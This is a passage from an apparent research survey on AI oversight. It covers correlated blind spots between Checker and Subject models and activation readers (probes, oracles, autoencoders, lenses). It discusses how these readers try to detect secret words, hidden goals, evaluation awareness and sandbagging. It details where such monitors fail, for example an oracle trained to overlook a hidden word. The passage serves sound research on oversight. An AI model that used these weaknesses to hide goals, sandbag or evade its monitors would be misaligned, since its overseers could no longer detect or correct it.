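Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The second term assumes that an unrelated model spreads its wrong answers evenly. κ is 0 when the models agree as often as their accuracy implies, and positive when they agree more often.

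Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, are certain of every answer, and each get 80 right. They are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10, and on 6 of those 10 they choose the same wrong option. They therefore agree on 76 questions, so c_obs is 0.76. Unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree on about 0.653 of the questions (0.64 + 0.04/3). That gives κ = 0.107/0.347, or 0.31. If the two models had chosen different wrong options on all 10, κ would be 0.13. An older measure called error consistency gives 0.38 in both cases, because it depends only on whether each model was right or wrong.

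Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade free-text answers to 8,707 questions without giving them an answer key. Graders gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since good models resemble good graders, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 with accuracy held constant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

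They also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes were. This is worrying because it suggests that better Checkers may not be more independent. However, the result is only a correlation, and it comes from multiple-choice tests. To show that similarity causes lenient grading, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that.

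### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler count, using more than 350 models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was about 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

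Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were more accurate. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key also makes two right answers look like a shared error. Such mistakes would make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors than of a weak one's, so they could explain some of the convergence both studies found.

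The 60% is not a miss rate either. Suppose a Checker solves each question itself and passes the Subject model's answer if it matches its own. It passes an error only if it has chosen the same wrong option. If the Checker is wrong on half of the questions that the Subject model gets wrong, and chooses the same option in 60% of those cases, its miss rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

When Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of marking, the Checkers overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated stronger models, because a right answer gets no credit when the Checker gets the question wrong.

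In practice, a Checker usually reads the proposed solution before it decides. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models in this role on nine sets of problems. They measured verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers the Checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the Subject's answers. In the opening example, a Checker that accepts all 90 correct answers and 2 of the 10 wrong ones has a gain of 7.8 percentage points (90/92 minus 90/100). If it accepts 6 wrong answers, the gain is only 3.8 points.

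Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model in another family check them. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly fewer from models in other families.

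Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer families gained so little from a second look at their own work partly because they had already checked their solutions once while writing them and missed the errors that remained. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

### Open-ended work

Agents mostly write code and reports, without a list of answer options that could steer two models towards the same mistake. Studies published in 2026 on such work report lower figures for overlap in errors, but they measure something different.

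In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of Korean-language work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. When two fresh sessions of the same Claude model reviewed a piece, they shared 52.2% of their findings on average. A Claude review shared 46.1% of its findings with one by GPT-5.4 and 36.5% with one by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model.

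One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But this comparison used the best of three Claude runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors. With other combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found as few as 44.7% and the Claude pairs as few as 30.0%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed pair may therefore have done better than the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model.

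The reviewers still tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the planted errors, but 69% of those that Claude had missed. This may be because some errors are hard for anyone to find. Claude also planted these errors on request, so they may differ from the accidental errors that a Checker of its work needs to catch.

Using a second model also introduced new false alarms. Song attributed 187 of 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, based on a rough keyword count. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature known to Claude didn't exist.

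Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave Checkers a research report or the record of a coding agent's work, along with one requirement, and asked whether the work met it. People had labelled all 2,458 cases. The best Checkers scored 94.7% on research and 89.4% on coding, close to the human annotators' 94.5% and 90.5%. (The score averages accuracy on requirements that the work met and on those it didn't.)

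Three of the leading Checkers, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made mostly different mistakes. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by 16.1% in research and 20.6% in coding.

This favors combining the two Checkers, but it doesn't mean their errors are independent. Their scores imply error rates of roughly 7% in research and 13% in coding. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors that either Checker made, two models with those error rates and independent errors would overlap by only about 4% in research and 7% in coding.

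The overlap also combines two kinds of mistake, rejecting good work and accepting bad work. In coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Claude were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict Checker's wrongful rejections can't coincide with a lenient one's wrongful acceptances, because they occur on different work. Two lenient Checkers could still accept much of the same bad work, even if the average overlap is low.

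### Why the percentages don't line up

Comparing 60% with 16.1% does not show that errors are less correlated in open-ended work. Suppose two models each answer the same 100 four-option questions with certainty. Each gets 10 wrong, including 2 that they both get wrong, and they choose the same wrong option on each of those 2.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both err, as in Kim and colleagues | 2/2 | 100% |
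| Shared errors among all errors, as in Peng and colleagues | 2/18 | 11% |
| Chance-adjusted similarity, as in Goel and colleagues | (0.84 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) | 0.14 |
| Errors missed if one model marks the other by its own answers | 2/10 | 20% |

The first measure ignores questions that only one model got wrong. For yes-or-no verdicts like those in the study of requirements, it would always be 100%, because each question has only one wrong verdict.

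Song's percentages measure how much two reviews overlap in the errors they find, not in the errors they miss. In the mixed pair of reviews, Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 35 of the 85 errors that at least one of them found, an overlap of 41%. They both missed 65 of the 115 that at least one of them missed, an overlap of 57%. The only figure in the table that a user of the Checker needs is the miss rate in the last row, and it has to be measured for the user's own pair of models and kind of work.

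### Batches of planned actions

Two Checkers can also fail together because both lack the same evidence. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studies Checkers that approve an agent's actions before it carries them out. The researchers varied how many planned actions the Checker reads at once. They paired each plan containing a faulty action with a copy in which that action was correct. A Checker's score was the share of faulty plans it rejected minus the share of sound plans it rejected.

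All six Checkers scored best on plans of one or two actions. On retail tasks, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.60 with two actions and 0.04 with eight. It rejected 97% of the faulty longer plans, but also 93.5% of the sound ones. Much of the drop in score occurred because the agent hadn't yet carried out the earlier actions in the plan, so the Checker didn't have their results. When Han and colleagues supplied those results, the score for eight actions rose to 0.49.

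### Four sources of blind spots

A missed error in any of these experiments can result from shared training, a lack of information or skill, or the wording of the question. These causes often occur together but need different remedies.

Shared training makes both models prone to the same wrong answer. If an equally capable Checker from another family catches the error, that is a sign that shared training caused it. Asking the same Checker again helps little because its repeated verdicts share the same weakness. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among a Checker's own verdicts removed some random mistakes, but nearly all of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. The convergence that Goel and Kim found suggests that unrelated Checkers may also become harder to find.

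When a Checker misses an error because it lacks information, switching it to a different model may not help. The error might lie in a result that the Checker never saw, as in the batches of actions, or in a step that the Subject model left out of its chain of thought. Supplying the missing evidence both tests for this problem and fixes it, but a Checker that sees only text can't get a step that the Subject never wrote down. Checkers that read activations also miss some information.

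A Checker may accept a convincing error because it shares training with the Subject or because it lacks the skill to spot the error. A much weaker Checker can fail this way even if the two models have nothing in common. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes maths tests in which the same Checker reviewed Subject models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The Checker missed a larger share of the stronger models' errors, plausibly because the mistakes a stronger model still makes are subtler. Each result comes from a single training run. If the pattern holds, the risk of missed errors is greatest when a company saves money by pairing a capable Subject with a cheap Checker.

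When a Checker lacks skill, the remedy is to use a better Checker or choose a task that is easier to check than to solve. A completed Sudoku, for example, takes little skill to check because it only has to be compared against the rules. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more on puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one.

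Finally, a Checker with the skill and the evidence may still miss an error because of the question it receives. Jin and colleagues' models did better at looking for one specific detail than at judging a whole answer. Peng and colleagues found that an instruction to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so the best wording depends on the Checker. Asking about four or five requirements at once lowered every tested model's coding score, often by more than ten points.

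## Experiments on models that read another model's activations

A reasoning step that the Subject model never wrote down may still have left traces in its activations, and researchers have built several kinds of reader to look for them. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that tests for one property.

### What a probe's score means

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for whether a statement is true. She collects a thousand statements that she knows to be true or false, runs the model on each, and saves the activations at one layer. She then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

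p = g(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. Here h is the saved list of activations, w · h means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and g squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2, the total is 0.7 and the probe gives the statement about a 67% chance of being true. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same. Training changes only w and b, never the model.

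The researcher scores the probe on statements that weren't used to train it. One common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe rates a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff she chooses between "true" and "false".

A high score shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues also warn that the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. A flexible enough probe can also learn a pattern that depends little on the model.

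To test for that last problem, researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. If a probe gets 92% on the real labels and 88% on random ones, the four-point difference is weak evidence that the model represents the property. Low accuracy on the real labels is also ambiguous, because the model may represent the property in a form that the probe is too simple to extract.

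Probes run fast enough for companies to use them for monitoring, but someone has to decide in advance what to look for and collect labelled examples of it. They are therefore more useful for detecting a known danger than for helping an auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something but doesn't know what.

### Asking in words

An activation oracle is meant to fill that gap. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the Subject model, which they fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights. It works like this:

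1. The Subject model reads a prompt, and software records its activations for some of the tokens at one layer, typically halfway up.
2. The oracle gets a prompt of its own, which contains the layer number, one placeholder token (a question mark) for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
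4. The oracle carries on as usual and writes an answer.

The addition in step 3 follows the formula

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

where h is the oracle's activation, v is the recorded one, and the bars stand for length. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), the software shrinks v to (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). Only the direction of v gets through, so activations of very different sizes all arrive at a strength the oracle can handle.

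The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answered questions about the Subject's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), such as what tone the assistant was using. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones. Examples of this last kind need no labels, so they can be made from any text. Training a model with 8 billion weights took 10 hours on one graphics processor.

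The tests were very different from the oracle's training. In one, 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, and the word wasn't in the prompt. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to activations from earlier layers. On a task where the secret was a coded instruction, the margin was smaller, 59% to 52%.

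Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracle on models fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage risk-taking in extreme sports. They gave it the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's on the same harmless prompt. A second model then read the oracle's answers and guessed what the fine-tuning had done. The guesses averaged 2 out of 5, level with an earlier method that needs about 100 trial tuning runs for each task. A score of 2 meant that the guess identified the subject matter, such as risky finance, while higher scores required recognizing that something was wrong with the model.

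Most of these models behaved well outside their narrow subject, so higher scores may not have been possible. Still, an auditor who learns that a model was trained on financial advice doesn't yet know that the advice was bad. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, which only the developer might have.

### Reading the state or rebuilding the text

Activations near the end of a passage retain much of its text, so an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion. It can make an oracle look good even when it finds nothing that a text-only Checker would miss. Training encourages text inversion because one of the training tasks is to predict neighbouring tokens.

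The secret-word game mostly avoids this problem, as long as the activations come from the prompt and not from the Subject's hints. Another of Karvonen and colleagues' tests does too. In that test, the Subject had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the prompt gave only a name. When asked for facts such as that person's favourite food, oracles built on open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle built on Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. These oracles get some information from the activations that isn't in the text, but not reliably.

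In March 2026 Jakkli and colleagues reported having more trouble with the oracles on safety questions. They found that the oracles invented details and that about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. The oracles also scored close to chance on tasks such as detecting sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear.

Some of that last result came from the scoring. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 40% when the answer is yes and 10% when it is no. It will always answer "No", so its accuracy on an even mix is 50%, even though its probabilities separate the two cases perfectly. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, where the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83 on a sycophancy task.

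They also changed the training, and the most effective change was a new set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a chain of thought that the Subject had written, cut it in two, and wrote a question about the second part. The question was meant to be one that a reader couldn't answer from the text of the first part but might be able to answer from the activations. The researchers also trained on text that the Subject had written, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and injected them more strongly.

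On Bauer and colleagues' benchmark, where chance scores 0, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The team calls the gains in capability marginal and the gains in usability substantial, because the answers were more specific and followed instructions better. The oracles still frequently invented details. The same team designed the benchmark and the training, so an independent test would be useful.

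The new questions may not rule out text inversion either. The oracle is a copy of the Subject, so it could reconstruct the first part of the reasoning from the activations and work out what it would write next. It might then do better than an outside reader of the same text, even if it read nothing from the Subject's state beyond the words.

### When to believe the answer

An oracle that is right a fifth of the time could still be useful if it indicated which fifth. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of attaching a confidence to each answer. They used the secret-word game with 20 words and four oracles, and tested every method 6,000 times on each oracle. Here are the results for the oracle they built on Qwen3.6-27B:

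| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 20 candidate words | 53.3% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22.5% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 23.4% | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 23.2% | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote | 23.4% | 0.75 | 0.40 |

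Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is low if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The AUC here is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

A Checker learns nothing useful by asking the oracle how sure it is. This oracle's written confidence was higher, on average, for wrong answers than for right ones, and the oracle built on Gemma-2-9B wrote 100 almost every time.

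Scoring the candidates directly worked best on every oracle and more than doubled the accuracy on two of them, which shows that the oracles held information that was missing from their written answers. When their free answers were wrong, they were mostly "secret", "password" or some other word that wasn't on the list. Scoring the candidates found the right word in between a third and half of those cases.

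But this requires a list of possible answers, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't have one. Torrielli and colleagues call that the hardest and most important case. They advise asking many times and starting with the answers that recur. In Bauer and colleagues' version, the oracle answers ten times and the Checker keeps an answer only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word game, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% among the answers kept, but the Checker kept an answer for only 19.4% of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, it would give about 183 right answers, 11 wrong ones and no answer to the other 806.

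Asking ten times won't help, however, if the oracle has learned never to say a certain word.

### An oracle that learned not to say "leaf"

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. One would expect the oracle trained on the leaf model to become especially good at reading that model.

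The opposite happened. The following figures are for the models whose fine-tuning consisted entirely of the word game and which gave helpful hints:

| Training activations came from | Exact word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The blind spot depended on the oracle's training. When a Subject hid both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the reverse. Bersia and Gaintseva report that the oracles with blind spots often remained confident while favouring a wrong word.

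The information was still present in the oracle's own activations, where a probe could identify the word far more often than chance. The researchers also removed the oracle's fine-tuning from a few layers at a time, and removing it from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the right word. This is better evidence than the probe result because it shows that the oracle could use the word once those layers were restored.

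A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the hidden word because it was present in every training example and never helped with any answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original model and then used them on fine-tuned copies, so a secret added in fine-tuning was not present in the oracles' training. But if the original model already had a hidden goal that influenced all of its activations, that goal would be present throughout the oracle's training, just as "leaf" was, and the oracle might learn to ignore it too.

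That is an extrapolation from five words and one small model. With stricter Subjects, which refused to discuss the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller. Some of the high scores may also reflect text inversion. The activations came from the Subjects' replies, so an oracle could have rebuilt a good hint and guessed the word from it.

The experiment also shows that a probe's score can be misleading. Probes on the Subjects' activations identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even while the Subjects were handling unrelated requests. But activations from the same fine-tuned copies appeared in both the training and the test data, so, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge, the probes might have been recognising the copy rather than the word.

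### Turning a description back into numbers

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits the questions they can be trained on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't need known answers. It uses two models that both start as copies of the Subject model. A verbalizer reads an activation and writes a description of it, and a reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction closely matches the original.

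They measure the match as

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. The systems in the study reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good match shows that the description carries information about the activation, but doesn't show that its sentences are true. The two parts could learn a private code in which "the user is angry" stands for something else. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both parts on ordinary summaries of text, and then penalised the verbalizer when its output differed too much from normal language. The descriptions still contain false statements. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might mention a king who isn't in the passage. The researchers found that the general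 theme is usually right, and that claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

In one test, the researchers edited the descriptions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description of the model's activations mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Then they added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. In about half the attempts, the model's line changed as intended, most often ending in "mouse" or "house", though some lines made little sense.

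In one case, the training data provided a more convincing check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written in English. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. Anyone with access to the data can confirm this without trusting the verbalizer.

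The researchers also used the system to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The researchers could not compare the descriptions with what the model actually believed, so they checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote a test to be more realistic.

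Text inversion could produce both results. A verbalizer that rebuilt the transcript and detected that it looked like a test would show the same pattern, regardless of what the Subject had detected. Summarising nearby text is also the first task the verbalizer learned.

### Words a model is about to use

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took a different route in July 2026, with a reader that isn't a language model. Their Jacobian lens looks for verbalizable representations, meaning activity that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this over many prompts and get a fixed grid of numbers for each layer:

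J = average of (change in final activations / change in activations at this layer)

The lens scores each word in the model's vocabulary by multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's final word-scoring step. Suppose an activation has two entries, (2, 1). If each unit of the first entry adds 0.5 to the score for "France" and each unit of the second adds 0.1, "France" scores 1.1. If they add −0.2 and 0.9 to the score for "China", "China" scores 0.5, so the lens ranks "France" higher.

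Because J is a fixed grid, the lens can't generate a made-up explanation the way an oracle or verbalizer can. But it outputs only single tokens. If a model splits "photoperiodism" into pieces and only "photo" shows up, the reader can't tell which word it belongs to. The lens is also informative only in the middle and later-middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way up in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers validated it mainly by intervening on the model's representations. Anthropic reports that these representations affect how well Claude does on multi-step tasks, even though they are smaller in magnitude than others. Once the representation of "France" is active, the model can then name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked all such representations, Claude still talked normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

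That makes the lens well suited to reading the hidden middle steps of deliberate reasoning, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example. It also limits what the lens can rule out, because, according to Anthropic, most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve these representations.

### A test with a known answer

Detecting evaluation awareness has become a pressing use for models that read activations. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% compared with 12.5%), but mentioned being tested less often unprompted (2.3% compared with 11.0%). Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point out that a Checker reading only the written reasoning can't distinguish a model that notices fewer tests from one that has stopped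 mentioning them. Asking the model later doesn't settle what it noticed at the time, because the question may prompt the thought.

The researchers therefore fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that write the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most mentions of tests and of the symbol from the model's reasoning. The readers were then scored on how well they predicted, from earlier activations, whether § would appear in the final answer. The researchers had built every reader on the original model, so none could have learned what § meant.

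The symbol's frequency did depend on what the model was told about being tested. When the researchers told the model in its instructions that the conversation wasn't an evaluation, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset where they tried this. On one set of harmful requests, telling the model that it *was* being evaluated raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%.

The table gives the AUC for the best probe, the best way of reading the lens and the best oracle question, all taken just before the model began to reason.

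| Source of the prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these modest figures overstate how well the methods work. Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes, 22 ways of reading the lens and 18 ways of reading the oracle, and the table shows only the best of each. Also, every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.53 for the probe, 0.66 for the lens and 0.56 for the oracle.

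The researchers also asked the original model, without the oracle training, the same questions they had asked the oracle. It scored 0.58 on the best of the 18 readings, so the training had added little.

The symbol may be the wrong standard for scoring the readers. Left to itself, the model wrote § on nearly every question in a standard multiple-choice exam but on only 5% of those harmful requests, so it seems to respond to the format of an exam more than to suspicion about the user's motives. A reader that correctly detects suspicion would therefore score badly here. The researchers also tried later points in the reasoning, in case the model recognised a test only after the point the readers were tested on. The probes were close to chance there on WildChat and Triggers.

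This result is compatible with the more favourable one from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who showed that descriptions mention testing more often, on average, for material that looks more like a test. Donnelly and colleagues asked for a verdict on each conversation, which a Checker would need before discounting a particular result. They didn't test natural language autoencoders.

### Does it beat reading the text?

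A fair comparison needs a hidden behaviour that the organisers know about and the Checkers don't. Researchers call this setup an auditing game, in which one side trains a model to hide something and the other side tries to find it. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

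Sandbagging is a natural place to look for an advantage from reading a model's activations. A model that can do a dangerous task but deliberately gives a wrong answer produces the same text as a weaker model that made a mistake. A Checker that sees only the answer can't tell them apart, but one that sees the activations might. The game matters because it tests very different kinds of methods on the same hidden behaviour, so their results can be compared in a way that scores on separate benchmarks can't.

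In reported direct comparisons, methods that read a model's internals have done slightly better than black-box methods. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret. In that black-box method, the auditor begins the user's next message with words like "The secret is" and has the model complete it. This works without access to activations, but it requires more control over the model's input than a chat window gives.

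Bauer and colleagues compared how well an oracle and a text-only reader could explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. With activations from only the last token, the oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5. With activations from the last 50 tokens, it averaged 2.10 and outscored the same underlying model answering from the full text. That score is still too low for a Checker to rely on the oracle's explanations.

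Reading a model's activations helped little on some tasks. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle could detect invented facts, but so could simple prompting. Bauer and colleagues note that reading the chain of thought can often provide the same information. When they gave oracles extra training on narrow tasks, the oracles consistently failed to beat a simple probe. A Checker with labelled examples of a specific problem should probably start with a probe, and one that can read the other model's reasoning should start by reading it. Oracles and verbalizers are most useful when the Checker has neither labelled examples nor readable reasoning, but their answers are also hardest to confirm in that case.

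Natural language autoencoders have produced the best result of that kind so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to an AI agent that was investigating a model that others had deliberately misaligned. The agent found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could find it without access to the training data that had caused the misalignment. It treated the autoencoders' descriptions as leads to investigate.

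### The reader is opaque too

The Checker reads activations because it can't see how the Subject reached its answer, but most of these readers are themselves networks whose reasoning the Checker can't see. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, describing their approach as a kind of black-box interpretability that gives answers without showing the mechanism behind them. One could train a third model to read the second, but the Checker couldn't see the third model's reasoning either.

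The usual reply is that a Checker can measure how often a reader is right without understanding how the reader works. It can plant secrets in some models, ask the reader about them and count the correct answers. People rely on many instruments that they have tested but don't understand. The test also doesn't require a second reader to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on, because whoever planted the secrets already knows the answers.

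The reply is a good one for cases that resemble the planted ones, but the experiments show that small differences between cases can greatly change the result. In Torrielli and colleagues' tests, accuracy varied about tenfold from one secret word to another, so an average over 20 words is a poor guide to accuracy on a new word. The choice of layer mattered almost as much. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle recovered 41% of the words from activations taken three quarters of the way up the model and 6% from halfway up. The researchers could pick the better layer because they knew the words. An auditor who didn't know them could pick the worse layer and conclude that there was nothing to find.

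The planted secrets are also simpler than the ones people worry about. Karvonen and colleagues point out that each of their models had learned one narrow behaviour, whereas ordinary training changes a model in many ways at once. Their secret-keeping models had learned to withhold information in their text, but their training didn't teach them to hide it in their activations. A success rate on such models therefore measures how well the reader does against Subjects that aren't trying to mislead it. This is much weaker than soundness, which must hold for every Subject, including one rewarded in training for fooling this reader.

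For states such as evaluation awareness, there may be no known correct answers to check a reading against. Donnelly and colleagues had to alter a model extensively to get them, so their findings are about the altered model.

The Checker can sometimes get around this by confirming the reader's report another way. For example, once the descriptions had pointed to the malformed training examples, anyone could inspect them. But this works only when the reader reports something, so the Checker has nothing to follow up if an oracle finds no hidden goal. The leaf oracle would have given the same kind of reassurance about "leaf".

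## Experiments comparing self-explanation with explanation by another model

The oracle that couldn't output "leaf" was a fine-tuned copy of the model it was reading, as most activation oracles are. A copy seems a natural choice because it already works with the same kind of activations. People who ask an agent why it did something similarly hope that the agent is better placed to know than anyone else. Both approaches rely on privileged access, information about a model's own workings that the model can use but an outside model with the same behavioural data cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the human example of hunger, which people can recognise without observing their own behaviour.

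An accurate self-report isn't enough to show privileged access. If a model correctly predicts that it would refuse to write a phishing email, the prediction may be based only on how AI assistants usually respond to such requests, and an outside model could have made the same prediction on that basis.

### Training two models on the same record

Binder and colleagues introduced the usual test in 2024:

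1. The experimenters run the Subject model on many prompts and record what it does.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the Subject to predict this behaviour. A typical question, which *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) describes, gives a prompt and asks what the second character of the model's reply would be.
3. They fine-tune a different model on the same record.
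4. They compare the two on new prompts. If the copy does better, that is evidence of privileged access.

Both models need the same data because any model can learn some things about the Subject from a record of its behaviour. If the Subject starts most of its replies with "Sure", a copy trained on 20,000 of them will learn this, and an outsider that has seen none won't. The copy would then do better without using any inside information.

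*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* points out that one model may predict better because of how it was trained, and not because it is predicting itself. Giving both models equal data doesn't rule this out. Experimenters can partly control for it by running the test in both directions. If Qwen is simply the better predictor, it should also beat Llama at predicting Llama.

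### Explaining features, patches and hints

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, report the best evidence for privileged access. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about a Subject:

- Features: what sort of text activates this direction in the Subject's activations?
- Patching: if activations from "Rome is the capital of" replace some of those from "Paris is the capital of", does the answer change, and to what?
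- Hints: if someone removed the hint from this multiple-choice question, would the answer change, and to what?

They ran the patching and hint tests in both directions. The table gives the share of answers that were exactly right.

| Test | Subject | Explained by its own copy | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
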